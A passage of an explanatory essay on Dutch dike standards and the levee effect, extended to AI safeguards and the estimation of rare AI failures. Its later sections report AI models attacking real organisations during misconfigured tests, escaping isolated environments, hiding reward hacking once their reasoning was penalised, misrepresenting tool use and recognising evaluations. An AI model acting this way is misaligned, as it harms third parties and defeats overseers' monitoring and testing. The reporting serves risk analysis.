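| 10% (small, deep polder) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% (large, deep polder) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% (shallow polder) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |

(ENW prints the second formula without the brackets. Read literally, that version would demand a stronger dike where more people can escape, but its table uses the right one.)

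The neighbourhood at greatest risk determines the requirement for the whole section of dike. A village in a deep corner of a polder therefore gets the same minimum protection as a city, even if the village has too few people to justify the expense economically.

The standards are also based on costs and benefits. Analysts looked for the flood probability at which the cost of strengthening the dike plus the remaining expected losses would be lowest. They valued each death at 6.7 million euros and assumed economic growth of 1.9% a year.

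The third basis for the standards is societal risk, the yearly chance that one flood kills many people. Analysts plotted the yearly chance of exceeding each number of deaths. If every dike met its standard, the chance of a flood killing 10,000 people would be about 1 in 100,000 a year. They judged the total societal risk for the country acceptable, so this basis served mainly as a check on the other two.

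The strictest of the three criteria usually set the standard, though politicians made the final choice. ENW's *Evaluatie normen primaire keringen* (2024) counts 37 sections where individual risk decided the standard, 67 where costs and benefits did, and 2 where societal risk did. In the rest, individual risk and the economic calculation gave the same answer. ENW's earlier account lists six sections, all in the southwest, with a standard that reflects the potential for many deaths.

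### Why individual risk misses growth

The formula for individual risk does not include the number of residents. Suppose a polder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding each year and nobody could evacuate. A flood would kill 1% of the people there and cause 100,000 euros of damage per resident. The polder's population then grows from 10,000 to 50,000.

| | 10,000 residents | 50,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
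| Individual risk per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths in one flood | 100 | 500 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Damage in one flood | €1 billion | €5 billion |
| Expected damage per year | €1 million | €5 million |

The polder exactly meets the individual target both before and after the growth, although a flood would now kill five times as many people. A target for individual risk alone therefore cannot show the levee effect when it takes the form of more people and buildings, but societal risk and expected damage do show it.

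Growth can raise individual risk indirectly by crowding the roads, which makes evacuation slower. If the share of residents who can leave in time falls from half to a fifth, individual risk rises by 60%. ENW estimates that a relatively small share of people could leave the densely populated coastal areas. Residents who become less prepared may also be more likely to die. But the formula uses analysts' estimates of evacuation shares and death rates, so the calculated risk would not reflect either change until someone revised those estimates.

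This limitation is hardly a reason to drop the individual target, which is meant to ensure fairness between places. A standard based only on total losses could leave people in thinly populated areas with very weak dikes. The Dutch system also needs the other two grounds because they account for total losses.

### How the standards respond to growth

In the economic calculation, growth behind a dike justifies a stronger dike. In a simple version, each extra centimetre of dike costs the same and cuts the flood probability by the same percentage. Cutting the probability by 1% then always costs the same, and saves 1% of the expected yearly loss. It pays to keep raising the dike until the expected yearly loss falls to a certain level, which is the same for a village as for a city. If the property behind the dike doubles in value, the optimal flood probability therefore halves.

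A town whose standard follows this rule can therefore keep growing without any rise in its expected loss, while the disaster it is exposed to gets steadily larger. (The real calculation is messier, partly because dike works have large fixed costs.)

In practice the standards change far less often than this suggests. They already account for the population and economic growth that officials expected up to 2050. The government reviews them every 12 years, and in the first review analysts looked for changes that would move a section's calculated requirement by at least a factor of three. Growth alone would therefore justify a new standard only if the value at risk reached roughly three times the forecast. Georgic and Klaiber's US estimate implies an increase of at most 50% for housing in a place that was already growing, which is well below that threshold.

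ENW supports the factor of three because the economic calculation is too uncertain to justify finer adjustments and because dike builders need standards that stay the same for decades. This is reasonable for engineering, but it makes the legal standard a poor way to detect gradual growth.

Assumptions unrelated to houses can matter as much as growth in property. The Dutch water research institute Deltares calculated in *Veranderingen in inzichten en gegevens gerelateerd aan de normering* (2024) that a lower official discount rate and slower expected growth would together tighten an economic standard of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,400. A lower discount rate gives future losses more weight. In the simple version above, property would have to increase 2.4-fold to have the same effect.

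Deltares found no significant change for most sections. In January 2026 the infrastructure minister proposed revisions that would all weaken standards, so the first review led to no proposal to tighten one because of growth (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2026). The limit would go from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000 for two sections along the River Waal, and from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100 for one on the island of Terschelling. The main reasons for the revisions are better flood simulations, a more reliable storm barrier and, on the islands, the recognition that people can reach high ground.

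### How many dikes meet the standards

The latest completed national assessment describes the dikes at the end of 2022. *Landelijk veiligheidsbeeld primaire keringen* (2023), by the inspectorate ILT, found that 38% of the sections met the legal standard. *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023), by the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, gives more detail on the 237 sections.

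| Result | Share of sections |
|---|---|
| Meets the legal limit and the alert value | 28% |
| Meets the legal limit only | 10% |
| Fails the legal limit | 36% |
| Fails by a wide margin | 26% |

The situation is probably better than it looks from these figures. The standards describe what the dikes will need in 2050, which is also the deadline for meeting them. A section many kilometres long can get a failing grade because of one or a few weak spots, and about a fifth of the grades were provisional. The national programme, the Deltaprogramma, reports that 80% of people already had the basic level of protection in 2020. This is compatible with the figures above because many sections have to meet a stricter standard than individual risk alone would require.

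The Netherlands can state its target flood risk much more precisely than the risk its residents face now. ENW's *Analyse grote overstromingskansen LBO-1* examined sections where the assessment had produced very large flood probabilities. De Bruijn and Stouten (2025), in *Herijking klimaatrisico's*, say there are no plausible estimates of how likely the dikes are to fail today, and that the figures they had to use are thought to be too high.

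By January 2026, after ten years of the current programme, dike managers had brought 230 kilometres up to standard, out of the 1,400 that need strengthening. Finishing by 2050 would take almost 50 kilometres a year, about twice the pace so far. *Resultaten evaluatie Waterwet, subsidieregeling HWBP en herijking HWBP* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2025) puts the cost up to 2050 at 14 to 23 billion euros, against about 12 billion available.

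Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, reports that the country spends just over 11 billion euros a year, about 1% of GDP, on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing. In September 2026 the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, who advises the government on these matters, called for at least 2% and said that even this would not prevent all the damage.

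### Building on low land

The standards bind dike managers but do not limit what a town may build behind the dikes. Developers do not pay directly for stronger dikes. The national government pays half of the main dike-strengthening programme, and the water boards, the regional bodies that manage most of the dikes, pay the other half. In Ouazad and Kahn's model, people settle on a floodplain because they expect the government to protect it, and Dutch law comes close to promising that protection in advance.

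A ban on building behind dikes would be impractical, since about 9 million people live in the area that could flood and about 70% of GDP is produced there. Much of the building there may be sensible. For a house that would suffer 200,000 euros of damage, an annual flood probability of 1 in 10,000 means an expected loss of 20 euros a year. At 1 in 100 it would be 2,000 euros, so the choice of site matters much more behind weaker dikes. The 20-euro figure leaves out the cost of keeping the dike strong enough as the neighbourhood grows.

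Dutch planners have a principle that soil and water should guide land use, which is meant to limit this growth in exposure. Deltares urged the government to apply it where much new housing is planned, so that potential damage does not grow and require stricter dike standards. It named the Mastenbroek area and part of Noord-Holland, where it expected the number of homes to grow especially fast. The levee effect is thus a practical problem for the people who set the standards, and it shows up in their calculations.

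There is less evidence that planners have acted on it. The Deltaprogramma (2026) for the coming year still lists anchoring climate adaptation in planning policy as a task. *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (Deltaprogramma, 2026) says that the country's water management will not be enough and that people will have to use the land differently. Yet the cover of the previous year's Deltaprogramma shows a new flood channel near Kampen with dikes that have room for a new housing district. The picture illustrates how closely flood works and new housing can go together, but it doesn't prove that planners ignored the risk, because homes on the dikes may be safer than homes on the low ground behind them.

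De Bruijn and Stouten projected that, if current policy continued, flood risk would fall sharply by 2050 because stronger dikes would outweigh the extra damage from economic growth and new building. After 2050, the dikes would be strengthened only enough to keep meeting the standard, and risk would rise again as growth continued and a higher sea pushed more water through any breach. They assumed that damage grows in step with the economy, though better-designed neighbourhoods could prevent this. In these projections, growth in exposure does not cancel the benefit of the dikes, but it continues under fixed standards.

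None of this shows whether the 2017 standards sped up or slowed down building. The requirements tightened much more in some places than in others, so researchers could find out by comparing building permits before and after 2017 behind dikes with large and small changes. If people build because the law requires protection, construction should have sped up most where the requirements tightened most.

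### What the public hears

In the 2026 letter, the minister says roughly that flood defences ensure everyone can "live, work and live safely", but also accepts that a dike can fail at any time, whatever its standard. Dutch policy now treats public awareness as the base layer of flood safety, beneath prevention, planning, emergency response and recovery. A leaflet from one water board, Waterschap Rivierenland's *De beoordelingen van de primaire keringen*, lists "more activity behind the dike" alongside rising water levels and better knowledge of the dikes. It therefore informs residents that exposure is growing, although its subject is keeping the dikes strong.

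It is unclear whether the explicit targets have reassured people. Mol and colleagues surveyed Dutch homeowners a year after the change, but there is no matching survey from before 2017.

The target is easy to misread. Someone who hears "1 in 100,000" may think it is the chance of a flood rather than the chance of dying in one. With a 1% death rate and no evacuation, the permitted chance of a flood is a hundred times higher, or about 3% over 30 years. The water boards told the minister that the method is hard to explain, and a paper from their association, the Unie van Waterschappen, warns that weaker standards could make people worry about their safety.

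Terschelling is the hardest case to explain. Under the minister's proposal, the permitted flood probability for one section there would rise thirtyfold, to 1 in 100 a year. The government can truthfully tell residents that their basic protection has not changed, because they could still walk to high ground, but their houses would be less protected from flooding.

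## When failed protection does more harm than no protection: levees and AI safeguards

When a levee breaks, the flood can be worse than it would have been on the same land with no levee. The levee may still have been well worth having, since it may have kept out dozens of smaller floods first. Safeguards on AI systems could have the same drawback, and several events of 2026 allow a partial test.

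### Why a breach is worse than an ordinary flood

On an open floodplain, a large river usually takes days to rise. The water spreads out, and most of it runs back when the river drops. A levee holds the river above the surrounding land, so if part of the levee collapses, water pours down through the gap. Without friction, water falling 3 metres would reach nearly 8 metres a second, or about 28 kilometres an hour. Friction slows real water, but close to a breach it can still destroy a house that would have survived the same depth of still water. In New Orleans in 2005, water from a breach pushed houses in the Lower Ninth Ward off their foundations.

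Land behind an old levee is often unusually low. Floods no longer leave silt there, drained soil compacts, and peat rots away, so the drop from the river to the land grows even if nobody raises the levee. After a breach the land fills like a basin, and the rest of the levee can trap the water after the river has fallen. This increases deaths as well as damage, which is why ENW's death rate for small, deep polders is about ten times the usual one.

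A levee may also fail without warning, because it can give way even when there is no high river for forecasters to see coming. In August 2003, a dike at Wilnis in the Netherlands failed because a long drought had made it too light to hold back a canal. About 1,500 people had to leave, though nobody died. In 1995, by contrast, the Dutch authorities had time to move 250,000 people away from unstable river dikes, which held. The levee effect adds to the harm by putting more people in the water's path.

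### Worse when it fails, or worse on balance

Suppose a town without a levee has a yearly chance p₀ of flooding and suffers a loss L₀ when it floods. With a levee, the yearly chance falls to p₁, but the loss when it floods is L₁.

- The levee makes things worse when it fails if L₁ > L₀.
- The levee makes things worse on balance if p₁ × L₁ > p₀ × L₀, which is the same as L₁/L₀ > p₀/p₁.

If a levee cuts the chance of a flood from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the expected loss is again the same as without the levee if a flood then causes ten times the loss.

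### The Sny Island levees

In *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA* (2016), Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues found both outcomes in the Sny Island levee district, where levees protect 459 square kilometres beside the Mississippi. The researchers simulated floods with and without the levees, allowed for the chance of a breach, and estimated the damage building by building.

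The levees prevented at least $51.1 million of damage a year, mostly to agriculture and a small number of low-lying properties. But up to 31% of the homes and 22% of the commercial buildings faced higher long-term risk with the levees than without them. The added losses came to $562,500 a year, about 1% of the damage prevented.

*Behind the Levee*, a UC Davis press release, attributes the higher risk to the catastrophic nature of levee failure. *Integrated Hydraulic and Economic Modeling of Flood Inundation and Levee Impacts*, an earlier conference paper by Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues (2014), gives a more specific reason. The buildings left worse off by the levees stood on higher ground at the inland edge of the floodplain, where floods had been very rare. By confining the river, the levees raised the 100-year flood level by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 metres, so water that got past them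 could reach buildings it would otherwise have missed.

Two buildings with invented figures show how this works.

| | Barn near the river | House at the inland edge |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of flooding, no levee | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 |
| Damage in one flood, no levee | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected yearly loss, no levee | $10,000 | $40 |
| Yearly chance of flooding, with levee | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
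| Damage in one flood, with levee | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected yearly loss, with levee | $1,000 | $300 |

For both owners, a flood is worse with the levee than without it. Only the owner of the house is worse off on balance.

The study compared the same buildings with and without levees, so its result does not depend on levees attracting people. This also means that the $51.1 million may be too high, because some of the crops and buildings might not be there without the levees. The Corps' 1962 estimates for New Orleans had the same problem. The researchers also modelled only a few flood sizes, with none between the 5-year and 100-year floods, so the yearly averages depend on how they filled that gap.

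The $562,500 does not include harm to neighbours. According to UC Davis, the levees raised the water at the town of Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 8 feet. The district itself is still far better off with the levees, and the study is poor evidence that levees in general do more harm than good.

### Four conditions

Failed protection can do more harm than no protection when exposure has grown, people have dropped other precautions, the failure is abrupt, or a single failure affects everyone at once.

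Growth in exposure multiplies the loss directly, by at most 1.5 on Georgic and Klaiber's estimate for places that were already growing. Lapsed precautions and an abrupt failure both increase the share of exposed property that a flood destroys, but that share can't exceed 100%. If an ordinary flood would have destroyed half the value of what it reached, together they can at most double the loss. All three then raise the loss at most threefold, far less than the tenfold increase needed to cancel the levee's benefit in the example.

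Deaths differ from property losses because ordinary floods kill only a small share of people. If a sudden breach killed 10% of the people present where a slower flood would have killed 1%, and 1.5 times as many people were there, the breach would kill 15 times as many. A levee could therefore reduce average property losses while increasing average deaths.

Suppose ten towns each have a separate levee with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year. If one long levee with the same chance of failure protected all ten instead, the average number of towns flooded per year would stay the same, but they would all flood together. The average loss would rise only if each town suffered more because the others had flooded too, for example because no neighbours were left to take people in.

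### Whether safeguards widen the use of AI

A safeguard on an AI system is anything that makes harm from it less likely, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering those requests out, monitoring what it does, or isolating it from the internet. Exposure here means who uses the system, how much they use it, what they use it for, and what it has permission to do.

In at least one clear case, protection has widened exposure. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic intended the safeguards to make wider use possible.

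The release could still have been worthwhile, as building behind a good levee can be, because the new users benefit from the model. The safeguards may not have been the only reason for the release. Organisations with early access were using the model to secure their software, so by June attackers may have had less to exploit.

Pinter's rule of thumb, as UC Davis reports it, is that levees make sense when they protect something concentrated, valuable and already there. The last condition is the most useful one for AI. Adding a filter to a model that people already use widely can only reduce the risk, unless it makes them careless. But if a company releases a model it would have held back without the filter, the filter also creates new exposure, as the levees did in New Orleans East.

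For a levee, engineers can estimate p₀ and p₁ from river records and soil tests. A new AI model has no comparable record, so nobody can yet calculate whether such a release makes things worse on balance, but it is possible to look for each of the four conditions.

### When the isolation was not there

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

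The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with the released versions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that this was deliberate, because the purpose was to evaluate the models. Testing this way is safe only if the isolation works. FEMA accreditation similarly makes one protection the reason for doing without another when it removes the duty to raise new houses.

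The missing safeguards probably mattered. Anthropic later checked the three main incidents against the filters on Claude Fable 5 and found that the filters would have blocked all three. Another set of filters, used when Claude works on its own as a programmer, would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these checks itself, on cases it already knew about, so the results may overstate how well the filters work. Still, they suggest that the tests would have done less harm if the testers had expected an internet connection and kept the safeguards on.

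In that case, protection made things worse when it failed, but the case is weak evidence about whether isolation does more harm than good overall, because isolation presumably held in a great many other tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking, and found no other incident as serious.

The false assurance of isolation also doesn't fully explain what the models did. Anthropic reran parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, but it did so much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Better information would therefore have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

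Adding safeguards helps less if the same thing can defeat several of them. Suppose isolation fails in 1 test in 100 and a monitor misses 1 attack in 10. If the two are independent, an attack gets past both in 1 test in 1,000. If whatever defeats the isolation also defeats the monitor, the figure is 1 in 100. Anthropic found a partial example in one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

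That July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, which is closer to a levee breach than to a gate left open. In a separate test that summer by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so that case is not evidence about false isolation.

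### Slow failures and shared ones

The Anthropic incidents were less abrupt than a levee breach. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone to stop it, but nobody noticed. An AI safeguard can fail for months without anyone realising, whereas people know when their street is under water. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it.

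There are also signs of shared failure. One outside partner built all the tests, and the errors affected four different models. In one test, all four runs attacked the same real target. Copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so others may well repeat one copy's mistake. But each run involved one copy working alone, and Anthropic found no coordination between copies.

### A penalty that hid the warning signs

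Google reported a case in which pressure on a model's reasoning made problems harder to see. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble, such as "reward hacking", in which a model in training finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not used for any released model, that penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the answers that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

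Taken at face value, these figures mean there were 1,260 shortcuts at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it did mention would have fallen only 10%, from 888 to about 801. The calculation is rough because the 26% counts suspicious features, not confirmed shortcuts, but it shows how misleading the 61% would be as a measure of improvement.

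In a similar run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a released model. But anyone who took the fall as good news might have relaxed other checks just as the need for them grew.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic ("CoT" is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Redwood, an AI safety organisation, argues that these accidents give a misleading picture of how the models behave. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on reading the reasoning when it assessed its models' risks. That limits the harm, because Anthropic could not have drawn much false confidence from a warning system it used so little.

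### Whether people check less

Experimental evidence indicates that people become less vigilant when a machine helps them. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that pointed out events needing a response. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded about 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events about 97% of the time.

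Experience makes people less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but it doesn't remove the problem. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

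Both experiments show that people rely on a machine that is usually right, so a safeguard that makes serious errors rarer could plausibly make people worse at catching those that remain. Neither experiment tested safeguards, though. A direct test would give two groups the same AI system with the same planted errors, tell only one group about the system's safeguards, and count how many errors each group caught.

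### Updates, withdrawal and the alternative to safeguards

An AI company can add a filter or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers much faster than a city can move houses from behind a weak levee. After the July disclosures, Anthropic tightened its monitoring and set new requirements for outside testers. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The improvement may not carry over to the real world, because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

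Speed helps only once someone has noticed the failure, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. An update can't undo harm already done, and a company can't recall a model once others have downloaded it. Some faults may also pass to later models. Redwood warns that if developers use a model's reasoning to start training its successor, the successor could inherit a tendency to hide things.

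A model also gets harder to withdraw as its use grows. A hospital or bank that has reorganised its work around the model would suffer if it disappeared overnight, so the developer would be under pressure to patch the model and keep it running. Governments face similar pressure to keep protecting a town once it exists.

The other major difference is what would have happened without the safeguards. A river floods land whether or not anyone builds there, but an AI system does no harm to users until someone releases it. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept Fable 5 restricted, its safeguards are responsible for much of the new exposure. If competition would soon have led Anthropic or a rival to offer everyone a similar model anyway, much of the exposure would still have come, with less protection. The same question applies to Jefferson Parish, which was growing fast before Congress approved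 the 1965 levees. For AI, a useful comparison would be how widely and how soon companies with weaker safeguards release models of similar ability.

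## How AI residual risk grows with deployment

A developer may report that an AI model gives a harmful answer once in a million uses. A statement of risk also needs to include how often people use the model, what they use it for and what it has permission to do.

### From a rate to a number of failures

If people use a system N times, and each use has the same chance p of failing, then:

expected failures = N × p

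chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The second formula gave the 26% chance of a flood during a 30-year mortgage, with uses now in place of years. It assumes that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The first formula holds even if failures come in clusters. For a rate of one in a million, they give:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
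| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

(A footnote in Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, treats the two quantities as equal for a million uses. That works only when the expected number is well below one.)

A one-in-a-million chance of flooding each year would be negligible for almost any town, but an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each use will fail about once a day if it is used a million times a day.

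As with a levee, if a safeguard cuts an AI system's failure rate tenfold and use then grows tenfold, the expected number of failures returns to its original level. The growth in use raises societal risk but not individual risk, so no user is worse off, and ten times as many people benefit from the system.

### What a clean test result allows

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so this is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this bound.

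At a million uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 300. To rule out more than one a day, the developer would need about 3 million clean tests.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They mention a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 930. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect the public to encounter behaviour that developers never saw in testing.

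The bound also assumes that the tests are independent of each other and resemble real use. Asking 100 questions 100 times each gives 10,000 runs but little evidence of how the model would answer a different question. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Adding up different kinds of use

Some failures do far more harm than others. UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the potential harm grows with an AI agent's access and the stakes of its task. A better measure therefore adds up the risk over each kind of use:

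expected harm = sum over kinds of use of (uses × failure rate × average harm per failure)

The figures in this example are invented.

| Kind of use | Uses a day | Failure rate | Average harm per failure | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 900,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 | $900 |
| Writing code that a person checks | 99,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $990 |
| Running live systems unattended | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

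Unattended work makes up 0.1% of uses but 84% of expected harm. If 9,000 daily uses moved from answering questions to unattended work, total uses would stay the same and the overall failure rate would rise by only 8%, but expected harm would rise more than eightfold. New Orleans had a similar problem when people moved onto lower ground while the city's population fell.

Real failure rates also vary widely between kinds of use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in UK AISI's summer test. The testers had given the model a hacking task, switched on internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. The 21% rate is relevant to anyone planning to run a similar model in similar conditions, but it can't be used to estimate failures across all uses of Anthropic's models.

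A rate can depend heavily on which uses are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the model might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The second covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from work where a break-in was unlikely.

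Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) usefully separates use inside the company from use by outsiders. It rates catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as less likely in outside use, although outsiders presumably use the models far more.

### Shared flaws, attackers and changing users

Copies of a model share its flaws, so their failures may not be independent. For example, two systems might each have a million uses a day and average one failure a day. If the first system's failures are independent, it would have a day with ten or more about once in 25,000 years. The second system might have no failures on 999 days out of 1,000 and 1,000 failures on the remaining day, caused by a faulty update.

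For the second system, the formula for at least one failure gives a daily chance of 63%, but the true chance is 0.1%. The formula overstates how often something goes wrong and badly understates how many failures can happen at once. Testing may miss the problem too, since ten thousand tests on an ordinary day would sample only that day's conditions and find no failures. The misconfigured tests were a shared cause of this kind in the four Claude break-ins.

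Attackers break the assumption of independence in another way, because they keep trying until something works and can then repeat it. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to be safe. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, the model had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Across the five models, the share after 10,000 attempts ranged from 18% to 99.5%. A company can block someone who sends the same request to its servers 10,000 times, but not someone who has downloaded the model.

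Ordinary users change what they ask, too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT by OpenAI researchers, tracked how often several models misbehaved after release. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during these periods, so changes in what users asked may not explain all of the variation.

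### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from tests that produce no harmful answers. They measured how likely the model was to answer each question harmfully, rather than recording only whether it did. They then studied how the highest probability in a set of questions rises as the set grows.

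They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger sets of questions. In the simplified example below, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
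|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Written as powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −6, −4, −2.7 and −1.8, so the exponent shrinks by a third at each step. A developer whose riskiest test question had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer would expect a hundred times as many questions to include one with a much higher chance.

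To get the chance of at least one harmful answer, Jones and colleagues allowed each question its own probability:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Forecasts for the riskiest question were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. For misuse questions, forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, based on 1,000 questions, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Such forecasts are too imprecise for a daily count of failures, but they could still help separate a negligible risk from a serious one.

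The forecasts for the riskiest question were too low only 34% of the time. This is reassuring because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, an underestimate can leave a real danger undetected, while an overestimate can cause false alarms or misdirect auditing.

Jones and colleagues did not test their method against attackers who adapt or users who change what they ask. Most of their misuse forecasts also covered only one exact harmful sentence per substance, not every answer that might help someone make it.

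Several methods from 2026 measure rare failures with less computation. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of a model, collected its harmful answers and corrected for how much rarer each answer was in the original. If an answer comes up once in 10 runs of the unsafe version and once in 10,000 runs of the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without a second model by using more of the testing computation on partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

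Reichherzer and colleagues reversed the changes from a model's safety training until failures became common, measured the failure rate there, and extrapolated back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. The method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled runs, whereas direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. But they tried it only on one small model writing short pieces of code. On some tasks the altered model rarely made the same mistakes as the original, and correcting its answers in the way Angell and colleagues do gave estimates more than 70 times too low.

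These methods estimate how often a failure happens once someone has decided what to look for. Williams and colleagues also looked for unexpected failures. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and checked the replies for misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no more accurate overall than using the previous model's rates, though they did better for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

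The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. At a million replies a day, that would mean 352 cases instead of the predicted 17. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service.

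The method is weakest for the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, but in a deployment with a million conversations a day, it would happen every ten days on average.

### Why test rates may not hold in use

The failure rate in tests can be higher than in ordinary use, because developers often choose questions that are likely to make a model fail. It can also be lower, if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

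Models can often distinguish tests from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests from full transcripts, it correctly identified 99 to 100% of conventional tests and misclassified about 5% of real conversations as tests. Replaying real conversations with a new model reduces this problem, and GPT-5.2 judged the simulated conversations about as natural as the real ones.

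According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's December findings, the institute found that in 96% of runs a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. The model did not necessarily believe this or act on it. But if suspicion did change its behaviour, most of the test runs might reveal little about how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

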